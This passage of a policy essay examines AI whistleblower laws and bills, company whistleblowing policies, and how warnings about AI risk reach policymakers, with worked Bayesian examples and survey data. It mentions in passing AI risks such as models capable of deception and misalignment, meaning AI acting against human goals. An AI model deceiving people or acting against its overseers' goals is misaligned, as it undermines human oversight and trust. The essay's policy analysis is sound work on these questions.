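The oldest is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, sponsored by Republican Chuck Grassley with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They may report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. They may report to a manager, a federal regulator, the attorney general, or any member of Congress. No contract, including a confidentiality agreement, can waive these rights.

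The engineer would probably qualify, but the phrase about an appropriate response is open to dispute. Suppose the company delays the release by a week and adds a filter that blocks requests mentioning power grids. Its lawyers could argue that it had responded, so the engineer had nothing to report. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete the phrase, because no similar federal law contains it and courts would need years to settle its meaning. They wrote for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, two groups that want strong protections, but their reading of the text is sound. The bill as drafted would require the engineer to prove both the danger and that the company's response to it was inadequate.

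An employee punished by the company would first complain to the secretary of labor. If the secretary did not decide within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a jury in federal court. An employee who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes lawyers' fees.

Double back pay can fall far short of what an engineer with unvested shares loses. Suppose the engineer earns $400,000 a year, holds $3 million in unvested shares, and spends two years out of work. The engineer loses $800,000 in pay and $3 million in shares, or $3.8 million in total. Double back pay is $1.6 million, so an engineer who wins is still $2.2 million worse off unless they return to the job or the court counts the shares as damages. With an even chance of winning, the expected recovery is $0.8 million, about a fifth of the loss. Gitau and colleagues call the case law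 on unvested equity unsettled and ask Congress to name equity in the bill.

The U.S. Senate's official record of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that the bill was introduced on 15 May 2025 and sent to the health, education and labour committee. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for its passage in October 2026. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

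The second proposal tried to get round that delay. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, but only the armed services committee had approved the Senate's. The amendment therefore still needed a Senate floor vote or a place in the final compromise between the two chambers, and there is no public sign that it has obtained either.

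In May a House subcommittee made a much narrower proposal. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department, with some provision for protected disclosures, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The programme would not protect an engineer worried about a commercial release.

The last proposal is the Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026 as a draft for comment before formal introduction (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Like Grassley's bill, it offers double back pay. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says the bill protects reports of "a violation of federal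 AI law". If the final text matches that description, the bill would not protect the engineer, because the release breaks no law.

The same draft would suspend state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models for three years. The suspension might cover SB 53's staff protections, which could leave a California engineer on a risk team with less protection than before. Laws of general application, such as New York's section 740, would stay in force. But the draft would also require large developers to follow a published safety framework and report critical incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. An employee who knew that managers were hiding an incident could then report a violation.

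In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's audit and transparency provisions as a separate bill (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It and the other bills will lapse in January unless Congress acts first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, and half of Grassley's group belongs to the incoming majority.

| Law or bill | People it covers | Who may receive the report | The engineer's position |
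|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal employees | Anyone, if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids it | No protection |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone who contacts the SEC | The SEC | Protection only if the company may have misled investors |
| California SB 53 | Frontier company employees who handle risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Protection if the model could attack by itself and cause a catastrophe |
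| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Supervisors, agencies, legislators | Protection, if based in New York |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Supervisors, government agencies | Protection, if based in Illinois |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, applicants and others | Company, authorities, sometimes the public | Probable protection, if based in the EU |
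| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) and defence amendment | Employees and contractors, past and present | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Protection, unless the company "appropriately" responded |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees and contractors | Not listed in the official summary | Probably none |

### What the companies promise

A company can promise more than the law requires. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies that had published a whistleblowing policy. It had done so the previous autumn, a few months after the dispute over its exit paperwork. Staff could raise concerns with managers or through an anonymous hotline. OpenAI promised not to retaliate against anyone who did so in good faith, and confirmed that staff could go to a regulator without telling the company first.

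AIWI ran a campaign that year asking the other companies to publish their whistleblower policies. One of them, which AIWI did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter, Rocket Drew reports in The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. Anthropic has since published a policy, and OpenAI has updated its own.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous models, allowed staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also contained Anthropic's most unusual promise, which was not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Because the promise covers public statements, it goes further than nearly every American statute.

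Publishing a policy is useful even if its terms are ordinary, because job applicants can compare companies' policies and journalists can check whether a company followed its own. But the company can change its policy, and American courts do not always treat a staff handbook as a binding contract. A promise not to retaliate also leaves open what counts as retaliation. When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026, it denied that their safety work was the reason. If that is true, the policy does not cover their dismissals, and if it is false, they still have to prove that their safety work was the reason.

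Their dispute also exposes a gap in legal protection. Korbak and Balesni had been talking to outside safety organisations such as METR, but neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill lists independent evaluators among the people who may receive a protected disclosure. An employee is legally protected when telling the state attorney general about a dangerous model, but relies on the company's consent when telling the scientists best able to check the claim.

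### When the listener is the government

Almost all the American protections for company staff cover reports to officials, so they help less when an employee distrusts those officials. An Anthropic engineer with a worrying result in March 2026 could have reported it to a federal agency. But the Pentagon had just labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the engineer might have expected officials to use the report against the company, whether or not they addressed the danger. A year earlier, when the vice president was mocking "hand-wringing about safety", the engineer would more likely have feared that nobody would read the report.

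Whom employees may speak to therefore matters as much as how strongly the law protects them. Grassley's bill would let an employee tell any member of Congress. Both parties always have members, so this option would remain whichever party won an election. SB 53 names no legislators, but it lets employees go to a state attorney general, who does not answer to the president. Under Grassley's bill, retaliation complaints would go to the labor secretary, who does answer to the president, so the right to go to court after 180 days is important.

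The 180-day wait to see a judge is too long for an engineer on an H-1B visa, who usually has only 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. The bill's ban on retaliation does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose adding it, along with court orders that could stop a punishment while the case continues.

They also want the bill to protect public disclosure when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, roughly as the European directive does. The present text protects an engineer who tells a senator, who can then call a press conference, but not an engineer who goes directly to a journalist. Until that changes, resigning as Coxon did or leaking anonymously will often be a more sensible way to reach the public than any route a statute offers.

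### People outside the laws

Laws against retaliation by employers do little to protect people who criticize companies they do not work for. A professor who publishes a frightening paper about a company's model may lose a federal grant, a company's research funding or access to its models, and no whistleblower law covers a decision not to renew them. The contractor statute protects employees of universities that receive federal grants, but only when they report wrongdoing or danger connected with the grant. Advocates have even less protection. When OpenAI sent subpoenas to its nonprofit critics, neither SB 53 nor the bills before Congress would have applied, because the critics were not its staff.

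The most serious omission from Grassley's bill is outside evaluators. Companies often give them access to unreleased models through unpaid partnerships. An evaluator might learn that a company had reported only its reassuring results, or had designed a test to make the model seem weaker than it is. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work, so a company could cut off an unpaid evaluator's access in retaliation without violating it.

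Narrow definitions have weakened whistleblower laws before. According to two senators who wrote the whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under it, many because the employee worked for a public company's private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would include the testers.

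The draft text of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require large developers to hire licensed auditors and give them unredacted records. An auditor who found that a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have seven days to refer it to the attorney general. A duty to report can protect candor better than a right to report, because auditors need less courage to do what the law requires and the company can hardly call them disloyal. But the audit reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might not learn what the auditors found.

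### Trade secrets and false alarms

According to The Information, AI developers, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets could get out. A report about a dangerous model might well describe how the company trained it. A 2016 federal law already gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and American industry has continued to operate under it. But that immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so it would not help an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law, and new protections would go further than the 2016 law does.

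The companies' worry is strongest when the listener is a member of Congress. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in the chamber, so a member could read a secret into the public record and the company could not sue the member for it. Congress could reduce this danger by protecting reports only if they contain no more technical detail than the listener needs to understand the risk. The engineer can explain that the model broke into a simulated grid in eight out of ten attempts without explaining how the company built it.

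Others object that a looser standard would produce false alarms. A company that has to delay a release because the engineer was wrong loses money and perhaps its lead. These laws protect employees who turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds or acted in good faith. But a mistaken private report to officials who can check it does far less harm than a mistaken viral post. If investigating one warning costs the regulator and the company $100,000 together, and a true warning prevents a $1 billion blackout, the investigations pay for themselves when one warning in 10,000 is true.

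That calculation leaves out the harm from delay, and it holds only if officials can still spot the true warning among thousands of weak ones. Debevoise notes that the SEC's whistleblower office complained of frivolous award claims in its 2025 report. Grassley's bill should attract fewer frivolous claims because it offers no reward, only compensation for people whose employers have punished them.

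A manager might also fear that poor performers will file a safety report just before they expect to lose their jobs. Grassley's bill uses the same two steps as SB 53, so the company can still dismiss them if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the report. A company that has documented its complaints about someone's work and treated other people the same way should be able to show this. It will be harder for a company that discovers misconduct only after the report.

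## What reaches policymakers

Officials who make AI policy hear from only some of the people who understand the technology. They get their information through a few channels, and when experts hold back, different information is missing from each.

| Channel | Who supplies the information | What officials miss when people hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | Witnesses whom a committee invites | Blunt answers, and witnesses who decline to appear |
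| Written comments | Companies, associations, universities, individuals | Objections that some members of a group would not sign |
| Government tests | Agency scientists | Findings in plain words |
| Company reports | AI developers and other large firms | Risks that might worry customers, investors or regulators |
| Outside reviewers | Auditors and testing organisations | Problems that employees leave out of interviews |
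| The press | Named and anonymous insiders | The names that would help officials judge a source |

Committees also decide whom to hear before anyone has a chance to be candid. At the May 2023 hearing where Sam Altman proposed licensing AI models, one of the three witnesses was a professor, Gary Marcus. All four witnesses at a May 2025 hearing were technology executives. Two hearings cannot establish a trend, but researchers could use published witness lists to count everyone who has testified on AI since 2023 by employer and by the party that invited them. The count would miss people who declined an invitation.

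Some policymakers see much more information about AI models than others. When officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations in June 2026, the administration still received the results, but members of Congress lost access to the public version. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A senator drafting a bill on pre-release testing may not know how much testing the government already does.

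### Two warnings from ten experts

An official can learn something from silence only if they know how many worried people would have spoken up. The numbers in the following example are invented.

The official starts with a 30% chance that some AI risk is serious. Ten experts have studied it and independently reached opinions. Each expert has a 70% chance of being worried if the risk is serious and a 30% chance if it is not. Two warn the official, and the other eight say nothing.

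Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability using evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A 30% chance means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. For each expert, the official estimates how likely that person's behaviour would be if the risk were serious, divides that by how likely it would be otherwise, and multiplies the odds by the result.

If the official thinks that every worried expert speaks, each warning multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and each silence multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. The eight silences overwhelm the two warnings:

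0.43 × 2.33² × 0.43⁸ ≈ 0.0027, a chance of about 0.3%.

Now suppose the official knows that only a fifth of worried experts speak. Each expert then has a 14% chance of warning if the risk is serious and a 6% chance if it is not. A warning still multiplies the odds by 2.33. But a silence multiplies them by only 0.86 / 0.94 = 0.915, because most worried experts are silent too:

0.43 × 2.33² × 0.915⁸ ≈ 1.15, a chance of about 53%.

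Two officials can therefore hear the same two warnings and reasonably do opposite things, one dropping the subject and the other ordering an investigation.

| Share of worried experts who speak | Chance that the risk is serious, after two warnings |
|---|---|
| All | 0.3% |
| Half | 21% |
| A fifth | 53% |
| A tenth | 62% |

A change of government can mislead an official who does not update their estimate of the share of worried experts who speak up. If half of them used to speak up and only a fifth do now, an official who still assumes half will put the chance at 21% when it should be 53%.

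The result also depends on the experts being independent, but real experts read the same papers. If the two who warned both relied on one test and would have agreed whatever it showed, they count as one expert, and the 53% falls to about 33%.

Party loyalties make the warnings harder to interpret. Suppose five of the ten experts are close to the governing party and five to the opposition. None of the worried experts on the government's side speak, while two-fifths of those on the opposition's side do. On average a fifth still speak, but both warnings come from the opposition's side.

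| What the official believes | Chance that the risk is serious |
|---|---|
| Opposition experts warn only if worried, and government-side experts keep quiet | 56% |
| Opposition experts warn whatever the truth, and government-side experts keep quiet | 30% |
| Opposition experts warn whatever the truth, and worried government-side experts would speak | 0.6% |

The correct estimate is 56%. An official who dismisses the warnings as politics stays at 30%. If that official also expects friendly experts to report any real danger, their silence lowers the estimate to 0.6%. One warning from the government's own side would raise the 30% estimate to about 50%, so experts who want to persuade a government may do better to find one ally inside its party than to recruit several more critics.

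### What companies report and what experts fear

Company reports are the easiest channel to check because anyone can read them. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. The documents were collected mostly in early 2026, and the companies were the 100 largest in the world by stock market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The paper estimates that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points.

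The same research group had asked experts about the same 24 risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 specialists from late 2025. The table lists the five risks they judged most severe alongside the companies' reports. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or hacking that could cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates power among those who control it.

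| Risk | Experts' average estimate of a catastrophe by 2030 | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies | Acknowledged by the 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% | 16% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16% | 9% |

Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. Companies mentioned discrimination most often. An official who ranked AI dangers by counting mentions in annual reports would learn almost nothing about how severe specialists think each one is.

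Few of these companies are likely to be hiding anything. The 100 largest include Nestlé and Saudi Aramco, and a food company that does not discuss an AI race probably leaves it out because it has little to do with its business. Companies tend to report risks to their own finances and leave out risks that fall on everyone else. A firm can admit that hackers might use AI against it without criticising itself, which may be why cyberattacks appear so often.

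The 13 large companies that develop general-purpose models, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, are a better test, because experts hold such developers most responsible for preventing harm. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, which is AI acting against human goals. It is hard to believe that the companies that left it out had never considered it. But they could have done so for commercial or legal reasons as easily as political ones, and nobody has compared their public reports with their internal ones.

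The review leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares were not publicly traded. Both publish far more about severe risks than most firms do. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies were then preparing to go public, and had to convince investors that business was sound and governments that their models were safe. An announcement like OpenAI's can serve both purposes, because it discloses a danger and advertises a powerful product.

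The experts' percentages also need caution. A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or, at a much lower threshold, more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues concede that some biases may inflate the figures. Each expert estimated only risks within their own expertise, and people may choose to study a danger because they already think it is large. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The order of the risks is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, although the top five had very close average severity scores, from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

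### OpenAI's economists

Officials badly want to predict AI's effects on jobs, and AI companies also employ researchers who study them. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish findings on economic harm. The data scientist Tom Cunningham had left the company that September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team left.

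Wired's article relied on four anonymous sources. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Both accounts could be true, because a team with a broader scope may spend less of its time on uncomfortable questions.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes the company as censoring itself. If managers blocked papers, there may be a record of their decisions, but if researchers dropped papers without being asked, there is probably no record.

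When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, the company disbanded his team and moved the team's economists under its chief economist, according to Fortune (2024). A company might do that to bring its economists together or to supervise them more closely.

OpenAI has since published research on job losses. In April 2026 its economists estimated that 18% of American jobs were at "relatively higher risk" in the near term. Kollmeyer reports in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* that they thought even those jobs were more likely to be reorganised or to grow in number than to disappear. The study is evidence against a general ban on the subject, but it does little to answer the narrower allegation that OpenAI held back bad news, because a company doing that would still publish good news.

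OpenAI also brings in part-time economists from universities, including Annie Liang of Northwestern. They have less to lose by disagreeing because they have a second employer, though they probably still depend on the company for data. OpenAI could show that it publishes unwelcome results by announcing each study before seeing the findings, as medical researchers register drug trials. Anyone could then notice if a study never appeared.

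### What gets through in private

Officials know more than the public record suggests. They learn of leaks through the press, as when 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies after reporters obtained Meta's rules for chatbots. People also speak more freely in private. For *Behind the Curtain*, Axios asked almost every AI leader it met privately which AI risk worried them most, and nearly all named a deadly pathogen that spreads too quickly and quietly to stop. Axios added that these leaders say the same in public, but "in more careful ways".

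In this case the careful public version still included the warning. A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta had signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons that asked for more safeguards. An official who read only the letter would know they feared such weapons, but might not know that this was the first thing they mentioned when they weren't being quoted.

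Nobody outside the room can correct a mistake or an exaggeration in a private warning. The people with access are mostly executives, who can describe their company's problems in the most favorable way, while safety researchers who disagree with them are rarely invited. The warning is also lost when the official who heard it leaves office, unless someone writes it down for the next government.

### The encryption weaknesses

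The largest known private warning about AI concerned encryption, which keeps messages and payments secret. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break it. The conversations had been going on since the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

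On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

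An expert would clearly withhold the methods even if nobody could punish them, because anyone with the methods might read other people's messages, and replacing the encryption used by banks and hospitals takes years. In July, when less was at stake, Anthropic had published a full account of an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use.

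The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but not slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and has an interest in the field's growth, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

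The secrecy still left room for confusion. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research that raised long-term doubts about the mathematics behind two standards for "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented this advice as following from Anthropic's research. On 5 December the companies said that the secret weaknesses had nothing to do with the NSA's advice and did not affect the new standards. Until then, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the weaknesses were in the encryption the government was telling people to adopt.

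Official wording added to the confusion. Otto quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other federal offices that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but also that there was "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. A careful reader can reconcile these claims, since the first is about the present and the second about the future. But Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

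A short early statement, without methods, that some older encryption had become less safe might have prevented much of this and given hospitals and banks several more months to prepare. Hostile governments would also have learned from it that there was something to find. Reasonable people could decide either way, but the companies and agencies decided without Congress or the public knowing there was a choice.

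### Asking experts anonymously

Saeri and colleagues collected their expert ratings with the Delphi method, which other researchers could adapt to measure candor. Each expert rates a risk and gives reasons, reads the other experts' reasons, and may then change the rating. The reasons are anonymous, so a famous professor's opinion counts no more than a postdoctoral researcher's. The panel went through three rounds.

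Many of the participants appear by name as co-authors, but the researchers published the answers only anonymously. An official can therefore check that the panel consists of real specialists without learning who said what.

Such a survey would be much more useful if it also asked experts whether they had told an official, or said in public, what they had just told the surveyors, and if not, why not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 of the 272 experts consider a danger serious and 30 of them have said so openly. Then a fifth of those who consider it serious have spoken, which is what the official with two warnings needed to know. Repeating the questions under the next government would show whether that share had changed.

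Surveys cannot replace the other channels. They collect opinions, but the most valuable information is often a fact covered by a confidentiality agreement, such as how a model behaved in one test. Anonymity also protects people who exaggerate, since nobody can later hold a wrong estimate against them. Organisers can limit this by including some questions whose answers will be known within a year and giving more weight to people who answer those well.

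### Confidential interviews

Outside reviewers can uncover facts about AI companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent organisation regularly check whether an AI company follows its own published safety rules. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission such reviews. The reviewer could read internal documents and interview staff. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had not reported to senior management.

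They also list employee self-censorship as an obstacle, and how the reviewer arranges the interviews affects how bad it is. If four of a company's 40 safety staff ask to speak to the reviewer and the reviewer meets only those four, a manager who reads a damaging finding has four suspects instead of the 40 there would be if the reviewer had interviewed everyone. Interviewing everyone doesn't protect the source of a fact that only two or three people know, so the reviewer should use the interview to learn which document to request, and then cite the document. The company should also put in writing beforehand that staff may answer the reviewer's questions. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 was partly about whether such rules existed.

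Homewood and colleagues suggest different reports for different readers. In the most thorough version of their proposal, the public gets a summary, while key outsiders, who could include government bodies, get the detailed results privately. That would suit a finding like the encryption weaknesses, where officials need details that would also help an attacker.

Reviewers may leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside contractors caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer paid by the company may also soften a report to keep the contract, in which case the reviewer self-censors rather than the employee. A government or an industry fund could pay instead. These reviews check whether a company keeps its promises, so a company with weak promises could pass.

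### Advisers who outlast a government

Experts might advise more freely if an election could not end their appointments. Congress acted partly on that idea in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment to explain science to members of Congress. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board. The office produced about 750 reports. Republicans won both chambers in 1994, and the next year the new majority, which wanted to cut spending, stopped funding the office despite its evenly divided board.

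Fixed terms have not been much safer in the executive branch. Hampton Dellinger was about a year into a five-year term at the Office of Special Counsel when Trump dismissed him. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the federal committee that recommends vaccines, although their terms ended in different years. Kennedy said that the previous administration had appointed every member and that Trump could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028, a reason any new government might share. Long terms protect advisers from the next government, but they also let an outgoing government choose the next one's advisers.

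A panel on AI would probably last longer if it were part of Congress, where the president could not dismiss its members, and if each party chose half of them. Replacing a few members every year would keep the panel's knowledge of a fast-moving field current. The panel would also help officials who distrust the other party's experts, because some of its warnings would come from members their own party chose.

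Panel members who must agree on one text tend to settle on the mildest sentence that everyone can accept, as climate scientists sometimes have. A panel could avoid this by publishing each member's estimate separately and anonymously, as the Delphi researchers did. If nine members put a danger at 5% and one puts it at 60%, officials should see the 60% and the reasons for it.
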